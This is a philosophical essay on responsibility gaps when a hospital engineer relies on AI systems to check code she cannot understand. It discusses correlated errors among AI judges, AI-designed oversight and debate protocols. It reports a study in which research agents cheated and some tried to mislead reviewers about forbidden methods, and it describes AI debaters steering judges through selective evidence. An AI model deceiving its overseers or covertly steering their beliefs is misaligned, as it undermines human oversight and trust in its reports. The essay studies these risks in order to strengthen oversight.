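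Just as the driver can slow down, the engineer can limit the protocol to changes that specialists could check if they had to. If the hospital also wants superhuman changes, no protocol she can test will cover all of them. Using one anyway may be justified if the existing software is also hurting patients, but she has to be able to say how much harm she expects to prevent, how far her evidence goes, and what would make her suspend the protocol. If she can't, she can't excuse a fault by saying it was unforeseen, because she had no good grounds for approving the protocol.

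## When an AI supplies the explanation, is the responsibility gap closed or moved?

The hospital engineer relies on AI systems to find faults that she can't, whether she validates a protocol in advance or judges each change herself. Suppose that the evening before the deadline, she gives the forty thousand lines of code to a second AI from a different company. It reports that the change is safe and gives a clear two-page explanation, which she finds convincing, so she approves the change. If a patient later gets the wrong dose, she can tell the family why she approved it, but her reasons will have come from a system she understands no better than the one that wrote the code.

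### The relocation argument

Call the decision to be approved D and the second AI B. A sceptic could argue that B has only moved the problem:

1. The engineer accepts D because B certifies it.
2. This can make her responsible for D only if she understands B well enough to know when to rely on it.
3. She doesn't understand B that well.
4. She could ask a third system, C, to certify B, but she doesn't understand C either, and the same goes for any further AI.
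5. So the understanding she lacked for D is now missing for B or C, and the responsibility gap has moved instead of closing.

Ancient sceptics similarly argued that every proof needs a test for good proofs, and that the test needs its own proof. Anyone who thinks AI help can close the responsibility gap has to say where the chain of checkers stops.

### When the chain ends with a person

Sometimes the chain stops because the engineer can check something herself. If B writes a formal proof and a small kernel accepts it, she doesn't need to trust B. If B objects that the hospital runs a different version of a library, she can look up the version number. But when B finds nothing wrong, the engineer can't check its report without repeating the search.

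B's explanation could also end the chain by giving her an understanding of her own. Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass on understanding just by telling another. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that testimony can give people moral knowledge but not moral understanding. In her example, someone who has always enjoyed eating meat learns from a reliable friend that it is wrong. She may know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out what follows for similar cases. Kenneth Boyd replied in 2017 that some understanding is easy to pass on by testimony. A driver who hears that a road is closed because a tree fell across it, for instance, understands the closure immediately because she already knows that a fallen tree blocks traffic.

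On both views, an explanation can help someone understand. Suppose B tells the engineer that each ward updates its own copy of the dose limits only every six hours. She can work out for herself that a ward may keep using an old limit for hours, and her colleagues can test this prediction. If it holds up, she has a reason to believe in the delay besides B's report, so the relocation argument doesn't apply to this part of the change.

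But this works only for the parts that are easy to explain. Where the code uses methods nobody on her team knows, she may be able to repeat B's explanation but not apply it to a new case. Two pages also can't cover forty thousand lines, so she depends on B to have chosen the parts that matter.

### Choosing which AI to believe

The engineer has to judge B instead of D on everything she can't check or come to understand. This may be easier. In a 2001 paper on how novices can choose between experts, Alvin Goldman gave the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A novice can't check the calculation but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day.

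Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: how well they argue, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether trying to choose between experts reliably gives people better-justified beliefs, even when the experts are human.

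AI systems make some of this evidence even weaker. Goldman thought a novice might notice which expert answers objections quickly and smoothly, but a language model answers that way whether or not it is right. B's track record is better evidence, but it will look better than it should if the hospital never discovered some of the faults B missed.

The engineer could also ask other AIs whether they agree with B. Goldman warned against simply counting experts, because if a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this is true in general. He seems right about a follower who chose her guru carefully, since her choice is some evidence that the guru knows his subject. Even so, agreement among a thousand such followers is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who each investigated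 the question.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

A third AI helps only if it catches mistakes that B misses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the mistakes of AI judges overlap. The judges had to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers already knew which one was better. They converted each panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

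n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same questions. On 400 questions, the results included:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models from three companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
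| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If the three leading models had made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time, but it was only slightly more accurate than one model alone. With this much correlation, when one model is wrong, another is wrong about the same question nearly 60 percent of the time. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, while the individual models averaged 71 percent.

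Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the overlap, and Hossain and colleagues could not identify what caused the overlap. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent, but on the first set of questions it was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. So the engineer can't assume a more varied panel will give her better verdicts.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. AI judges also scored models that resembled them too highly. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 percent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 against 41 percent). If B resembles the coding AI, it may approve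 the code too readily.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated even between two kinds of AI judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

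If B misses a dosing fault, C may well miss it too. Their agreement will then make the engineer more confident, even though C's verdict adds little evidence to B's.

### When AIs design the oversight

AIs can also invent methods for overseeing AI, as Wen and colleagues showed with their agents for weak-to-strong training. One of the agents' methods recovered 93 percent of the performance gap. It searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that seems to separate true answers from false ones, and gives more weight to labels that fit this pattern. It then adjusts the model to give confident answers that stay the same when the options are reordered. A specialist can still understand this method. If later methods become what Anthropic calls an "alien science", the engineer will depend on AIs both for the verdict and for the reasons to trust the method behind it.

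In August 2026, another Anthropic study gave AI agents a task that is easier to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems in AI models, such as deception, which public tests already measure. They left out scalable oversight because it is hard to supervise.

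The agents had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, so that people could understand what they had tried. This is a sensible response to the relocation argument, because a person who can't understand the AI may still understand the method it proposes. But the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, so AI monitors checked the code and whether the papers matched it. The code monitor ran on the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 cases, and in eight of these the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. The true number could be higher if the monitors tend to overlook the same tricks.

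In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research by AI agents could make a dangerous system look safe even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. Human approval shapes the agents' training, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people overlook. Some correct solutions may also depend on arguments that no person can follow.

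Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried about evidence that appears independent but isn't. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a new AI is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AIs behave, and it has a 5 percent chance of being false, that chance could be about one in twenty. (The percentages are invented.) Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight protocols, including debate, can't yet combine linked uncertainties like these satisfactorily. Someone who approves an AI based on such research might therefore understand every paper and still badly underestimate the risk.

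### What else a debate can convey

Even when an AI overseer's verdict is correct, the way it argues can influence what an engineer does next. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one AI correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

Another of their examples, set in a hospital, shows how even a correct answer can convey more than it states. An AI has to find a faulty prescription among thousands, and three quarters of the faulty ones come from the night shift. If the AI searches at random, it will report a night prescription three times out of four. If it always searches the night shift's records first, it will report one every time, and each answer will still be correct. A manager who reads many of these reports could easily conclude that almost all mistakes happen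 at night.

Holland and colleagues prove results about how much information a debater can convey in this way, but not about what a judge will come to believe. As a defence, they propose letting the opposing debater object when many small shifts in probability go in the same direction. Looking back over four times as many rounds makes it possible to detect shifts half as large, but gives the judge more to check. Their proof covers only one strategy for conveying hidden information.

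If an AI steers the engineer's beliefs like this, are her decisions still her own? According to the theory of guidance control, secret brain stimulation can make a person's conduct not her own, even if she responds well to reasons. Selective evidence is a much milder influence, and jurors still own their verdicts even though lawyers choose what to show them. But jurors know the evidence is selected, and each side can point out what the other has left out. The engineer may not notice that the examples in a debate suggest anything beyond the question she is judging, and the opposing AI has little reason to correct a false impression that doesn't affect who wins.

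Her verdict on the debated question is probably still her own, because she reached it on relevant evidence. But if the examples make the coding AI look more reliable with children's doses than it is, and a month later she stops double-checking those doses, it is less clear that the decision to stop is fully hers. The person who drugged the driver's tea is responsible for the crash, but an AI may have learned to steer its judges without anyone intending it to, so there may be no manipulator to hold responsible.

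### Human experts can answer for their part

The relocation argument may seem too broad, because it would also apply to the human experts people constantly rely on without understanding them. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and argues that believing them on the word of experts can be more rational than trying to work them out oneself. Burge holds that people may accept what others tell them unless they have grounds for doubt, which also supports relying on experts.

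A surgeon can be responsible for ordering blood of the type the laboratory reported without understanding the laboratory's equipment. Hospital staff routinely rely on equipment they don't understand, and if that alone removed responsibility, hardly any of them would be responsible for their decisions.

Relying on a well-tested AI for knowledge may be much like relying on an expert. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) proposes a way trust can provide justification and knowledge, and such an account could perhaps cover some machines too. But the comparison is weaker for responsibility. If a laboratory reports the wrong blood type, the surgeon who relied on it may be blameless. This need not leave a responsibility gap, because a technician may have been careless or a manager may have hired too few people. The surgeon can rely on the laboratory without understanding it partly because the people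 there can answer for their work.

Hardwig argued in 1991 that trusting an expert also means trusting her character. She has to be honest, competent and conscientious, and know the limits of her expertise. A human expert can vouch for her advice, since she can lose her licence or reputation if it is bad. B can certify the change but presumably can't vouch for it, because it has no standing of its own to lose.

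The company that makes B could imitate some of this in training by penalising B for wrong certificates. B might then become as careful as a good human expert. But making people careful is only one reason to hold them to account. The patient's family may also want someone to explain what happened, recognise the harm and apologise for it, and retraining B would give them none of this.

The company could vouch for B, as a laboratory vouches for its results. The chain of checkers would then end with people who can be held accountable. But promising to take responsibility wouldn't help the company's staff understand what B misses. If they don't know either, the relocation argument applies to them as it does to the engineer.

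### Could an AI or a hospital be responsible?

In 2021 Christian List tentatively defended the view that AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, as he thinks corporations already can. In earlier work with Philip Pettit, he proposed that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form moral judgments about its options, and controls which one it takes. These conditions don't require consciousness. List suggested that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or somebody else has taken on liability for it.

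If B met these conditions, it could be responsible for its own certificate, and the gap would close even if the engineer understood nothing. But critics doubt that an AI could be a moral agent. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms can't be moral agents because they aren't sentient, and that an agent has to be able to feel to understand what it means to hurt someone. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can properly punish a machine, since it can't suffer.

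List can reply that companies don't feel anything either, but their members do, and they may be ashamed of what they did together. An AI has no such members. Joanna Bryson and two co-authors warned in 2017 that if the law treated robots as persons, people could use them to avoid liability. A company might, for example, set up B as a legal person with no money and leave the patient's family to sue it.

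The hospital as a whole, including its staff and its AI systems, is a more promising candidate. It decided to use AI-written code, and it can compensate the family and change its procedures. On List and Pettit's account, though, the hospital has to be able to judge its options. It can clearly judge whether to use AI-written code. But if only B can explain why this dosing routine is right, the hospital can only repeat B's explanation, which gives the family no additional reason to believe it.

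Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that when people and machines work together, the people are usually in charge, and so mainly responsible, because they set the goals and supervise the machine. This is persuasive when they can actually supervise it. At the hospital, however, his view could make the engineer responsible simply because supervision is in her job description.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

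One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Many people at first blamed the operators, although the light couldn't show whether the valve was actually closed.

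The engineer could misread B's report in the same way. The report shows that B finished its review without finding a fault, but she may take it to mean there are no faults.

B's explanation may also make people more likely to blame her. Without it, she could say that nobody can read forty thousand lines in an evening. But once she has received a clear two-page explanation and signed the approval, a manager or a court may assume that she understood the change. The hospital would then have someone to blame, and the responsibility gap could easily look closed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that assigning legal responsibility to people who lacked the relevant control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

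The engineer is sometimes to blame. If B's report listed parts of the code it had not checked and she didn't read the list, that is her fault. But if her managers gave her one evening, no way to test B and a warning about rejecting too many changes, most of the blame is theirs. A useful test is what a careful person could have done with the time, training and authority she had. If the only way to avoid the harm was to reject every change she couldn't read, the hospital should not have put her in charge of approving them. She might still owe the family an answer, even if she did nothing wrong.

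## Can a person be responsible without understanding?

Suppose the hospital engineer did everything a careful person could have done in one evening, and a patient still got the wrong dose. Under the tracing condition, someone is responsible only if they understood the system or were in a position to. Several philosophers think understanding matters less. Some say a person can owe the family an answer without understanding the system, and others say the lack of a culprit isn't the real problem.

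### Blame, answers, compensation and duties

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is at least four gaps. When there is a gap in culpability, nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability leaves people unable to explain their reasons to one another, and a gap in public accountability leaves officials unable to explain theirs to a public body. The fourth gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. For example, a manager may sincerely believe that limiting the harm her products do isn't her job, or soldiers may know the law but lack the training, or the ability to resist their superiors, that they need to use a new weapon lawfully.

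Legal liability is not one of their four gaps, but it matters to the patient's family. If we add it and treat the two kinds of accountability as one, the engineer's case looks like this:

| Kind of responsibility | What it means at the hospital | What the person has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | The engineer did wrong and has no excuse | Enough about the risk to see that approving was wrong, unless she is to blame for not knowing |
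| Answerability | She owes the family her reasons, and perhaps an apology | Why she approved the change |
| Liability | The hospital or its insurer pays compensation | Nothing, if the law doesn't require fault |
| Forward-looking duty | She has to guard against wrong doses | That this is her job, and how to do it |

The entry for answerability is open to dispute. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who uses an AI to make a diagnosis and can't explain the diagnosis to her patient, because even the AI's designers don't know exactly how it tells sick people from healthy ones. She can explain why she relied on the AI, but not how it reached its result. The family could likewise ask the engineer why she approved the change or why the software set that dose. The engineer can explain her approval without understanding the code. A gap remains only if the family is also entitled to an answer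 about the dose.

### Answering without fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she isn't at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability.

His main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, and we can suppose he couldn't have foreseen it. He still has to answer to the parents, because he caused the death and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against accidents. His answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. But if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents again.

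Kiener supports this with an idea from John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to do what it required. If a father can't take his children to the beach today, he has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver's reason to protect pedestrians remains after the accident, and the next best thing he can do is answer for what happened. David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the careful driver has no reason to change how he makes decisions.

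On Kiener's account, the engineer is answerable even if she understood none of the code, because her approval contributed to the wrong dose and her job was to guard against such doses. The AI company's programmers and the manager who set the deadline are answerable too. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes because its software speeds it up when fog briefly seems to clear and its owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. The programmer and the owner must both answer for it, and neither can avoid this by blaming the other. When dozens of people are involved, though, it is impractical to question them all and unfair to single out a few.

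Someone might object that a gap remains because nobody is to blame. Kiener replies that a gap is the lack of something we need, and that it is unclear why we would also need blame once people answer to each other properly. Blame may still be appropriate if their answers reveal a fault.

A more worrying problem is that the engineer's answer might be empty. "I did my best" means something when a lorry driver says it, because people know what careful driving involves and can check his speed and his brakes. No comparable standard exists for approving forty thousand lines of code that nobody at the hospital can follow. Scalable oversight could let her tell the family that a second AI looked for faults in the change, that she checked its most serious objection herself, and that the same procedure had caught 57 of 60 planted faults. She could say this without understanding why the dosing routine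 works, but she would need to have checked something, so a persuasive explanation she couldn't test would add little to her answer.

### Taking responsibility at will

People who doubt that the engineer is already answerable might still accept that she can make herself so by agreeing to it. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that military commanders accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) objects that blame requires fault, so a commander who is at fault deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it, and agreeing can't make her deserve it if she isn't.

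Answerability works differently because it is an obligation, and people can take on obligations by saying so, as they do when they promise. David Owens argues that promises bind us because it is good for people to have some control over what others owe them. Kiener extends this to people harmed by AI. Someone who takes responsibility, even after the harm has occurred, gives the family a right to an explanation. The family can insist on it or waive it, so they have a say in what happens next. But the person taking responsibility must have been involved in developing or using the AI, since an offer from a stranger would not help the family and might insult them.

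Taking responsibility in this way has the same weakness as vouching, because a person can do it without knowing anything about the decision. A hospital could press a junior employee to take responsibility for every change, and he would then have agreed to become a moral crumple zone. If nobody volunteers, the family is no better off. The idea works better alongside strict answerability. When many people are already answerable, a volunteer gives the family someone they can fairly question. Good oversight then matters because it gives the volunteer something to tell them.

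### Setting the terms in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies strict answerability to AI agents that act too often for anyone to approve each action. In its example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her email, and it handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting with a student, such as that the slot is taken. But after a week, most of the people it has turned away are students, and supervising students is one of her main duties. If she had to approve each message, she might as well not use the agent, but looking only at overall patterns afterwards is too crude to protect what she cares about.

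They propose that she oversee it in a repeating cycle:

1. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should take into account, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. They call this document a normative agenda.
2. The agent works within the agenda.
3. She inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

If the agent causes harm, Baum and colleagues ask whether the agenda suited her role and whether she inspected carefully enough, not whether she foresaw that particular email. They hold that she has to answer for the harm even if she did nothing wrong on either count. Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable without an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and that she has no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that she had her opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions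 against harms of that type.

She can justify the declined meetings by showing that the agent was right to put urgent commitments first, or excuse herself by admitting that the agenda was flawed but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. If the agenda was good but the agent failed to follow it, the company that supplied the agent has to answer too.

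The engineer could write an agenda without reading any code. For example, she could require that no ward use a dose limit more than ten minutes old unless the network has failed, and that the AI ask a pharmacist whenever this rule conflicts with another. This would rule out the six-hour delay in updating the wards' copies, even if she never considered that the AI might make local copies.

One objection Baum and colleagues discuss is that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. A hospital could fill in every form on schedule while nobody influences what the AI does. They think their framework makes this illusion easier to notice but admit that the framework can't prevent it.

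Another objection concerns moral luck, where our moral assessment of people depends on things they don't control. Suppose two equally careful engineers write agendas, and one happens to mention units of weight while the other mentions network failures. If the AI then confuses pounds with kilograms, only one of them has to answer for what happens to a patient. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal changes where luck matters but doesn't remove it. They argue that whether an engineer is answerable doesn't depend on whether her agenda happened to cover the case, and that she has an excuse if she had no good reason to think of units.

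Inspection is the hardest part for superhuman decisions. The head of the research group doesn't have time to read all her agent's emails, but she could understand any of them. The engineer may be unable to tell from the code whether the AI kept to her agenda. Baum and colleagues say that a million justifications no human can read would not make a system inspectable, even if each were correct. The engineer would need critics, debate or decomposition to inspect the code at all, so the proposal can work only as well as those methods do. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should defer using high-risk agents until they can meet the requirements, which implies that the hospital should wait if the methods aren't good enough. Their account also covers only one person supervising AI agents, while at a hospital many people share the oversight.

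### A gap in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. They say that when a machine causes harm, either nobody did wrong and no blame is due, or the people who designed, built or regulated it are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is that a machine may be riskier than is morally acceptable, which they call a control gap.

There are good reasons for this view. The patient's family would surely rather the hospital had prevented the wrong dose than found somebody to blame for it, and blaming the engineer doesn't repair the software. On this view, scalable oversight is meant to make decisions safer, so a debate that halves the number of faulty changes is worth having even if the engineer learns nothing from it. Understanding is useful only as far as it helps her reduce the risk.

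Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggested in 2016 that failures should be as rare as technology allows, and that we should minimise the risk to each individual as well as the total. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming that people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. Engineers learned which precautions are reasonable partly from bridges that fell down, but people may not notice when superhuman code fails.

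Even a hospital that kept its risks acceptably low would occasionally harm someone, and the control-gap view doesn't cover what the hospital would owe that person. This is a reason to combine the view with strict answerability, as Baum and colleagues do.

### No gap, or a welcome one

Himmelreich (2019) denies the gap for a different reason, because he rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. If he is right, the engineer surely has control too, since the hospital installs nothing without her approval. But her main difficulty is that she doesn't know what she is approving, and control doesn't fix that.

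Daniel Tigard argued in 2020 that there is no responsibility gap because people hold each other responsible in several ways, and these practices can adapt to new technology. Even where nobody deserves blame, someone may have to explain what happened, and people can correct or withdraw the machine. This is partly persuasive, but having several ways to hold people responsible doesn't guarantee that any of them will work at this hospital. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025), denies a gap in culpability but accepts gaps in accountability and active responsibility. That seems closer to the engineer's situation. After a wrong dose, an inquiry can often find somebody who was careless, but it may be much harder to find anyone who can explain the dose or who had thought that preventing it was their job.

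The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era?* (2022) asks why a future with much less human responsibility would be bad at all. John Danaher argued the same year that some gaps in responsibility are welcome. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a scarce drug and two patients who will die without it. Whoever chooses between them has to live with the choice, and may struggle to. Danaher thinks leaving such tragic choices to a machine could spare people this burden without passing it to someone else, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome.

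Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, takes nearly the opposite view of military decisions. Drawing on Michael Walzer, he holds that people who use violence to prevent a greater evil remain responsible for that violence, and that this burden has to stay with the humans who decide whether to use force. But he adds that a commander may also dirty her hands by refusing to use an AI that could reasonably spare civilians. If so, she isn't entirely clean either way. The hospital is in a similar position, since somebody there decided to let a machine choose between patients.

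Danaher's argument also covers few of the harms that worry the engineer, because errors such as confusing pounds with kilograms don't spare anyone a tragic choice. Where the argument applies, oversight should check that the machine chooses fairly over many cases. A hospital might have reason not to ask anyone to understand and approve each choice, because that would give the burden of choosing back to that person.

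### When ignorance is no excuse

Even if the engineer doesn't have to understand the code, she may still be to blame for approving it. Ignorance usually excuses people only if they aren't at fault for being ignorant. Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen, damaging the baby's eyes. He doesn't know the danger, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith asked how far his failure to read it makes him to blame for the injury.

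Unlike this doctor, the engineer knows that she doesn't understand the code. Her lack of understanding may excuse her for not foreseeing the mix-up of units, but it is also the main reason to blame her, because she approved the change anyway. In criminal law, roughly, a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and a negligent person overlooks a risk she should have noticed. An engineer who approves the change while suspecting that the tests are inadequate is probably reckless. If it never occurs to her that dosing software might confuse units, she is negligent.

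A person can knowingly approve something she doesn't understand without being reckless. Whether she is reckless depends on how bad a fault could be, how good the evidence is that the system works, and what happens if she waits. There may be a strong case for installing new code on incomplete evidence if the old software injures a patient every week, but the case is very weak if the old software works well and the new code is only faster.

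Sincerely believing that a decision is safe isn't enough to excuse the person who makes it. In 1877 W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubts that an old ship full of emigrants is safe but talks himself into sincerely believing it is. The ship sinks. Clifford held him guilty because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. An engineer who lets a fluent AI talk her out of her doubts is in much the same position, unless she has good evidence that its assurances are reliable.

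Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that culpable ignorance is rarer than we think. In their view, a person is to blame for her ignorance only if it traces back to something she did while knowing it was wrong, and people seldom knowingly do wrong. Critics reply that this view excuses people who never think about anyone else's safety. But even if Zimmerman and Rosen are right, the engineer may still be to blame, because she might well know that it is wrong to approve code she can't judge.

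Oversight techniques can make blame fairer by leaving a record of what the engineer could have known. The case against her is strong if she ignored a critic's warning about units, and much weaker if three good checks found nothing. The techniques also change what counts as careful, because failing to run a critic that catches most unit errors becomes negligent once a hospital can run it cheaply.

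### The engineer who could not refuse

So far the engineer has been free to reject the change. Suppose the hospital would then have kept the old software for another week while specialists examined the new code. Waiting would have done little harm, so she needs a good reason for having approved the change that evening.

Suppose an engineer at another hospital could not have stopped the change because his computer would install it at midnight whatever he clicked. His approval then didn't cause the wrong dose. On Kiener's account, that approval doesn't make him answerable for the dose, although he may have to explain why he went along with a review that had no effect.

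The case is different if the engineer's approval does install the change, but a manager would have installed it had he refused. He is like Fischer's driver, who steers right without knowing that his defective car would have gone right anyway. Kiener similarly holds that the person who causes a harm must answer for it, while someone who would have caused it only as a backup need not. So the manager's readiness to install the change doesn't excuse the engineer from answering for his approval.

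Refusing might also have meant losing his job. If so, he may be excused from some or all of the blame, depending on how dangerous he thought the change was, and much of the blame moves to whoever threatened him. He is still answerable to the family, and he still had a duty to tell his managers that he couldn't review the change properly.

The engineer who can refuse needs oversight to decide whether she should. An engineer who can't refuse may be unable to use it to protect the patient directly. But if a critic finds a specific fault and he confirms it, he can report the fault in writing, and his managers can't then say that nobody told them.
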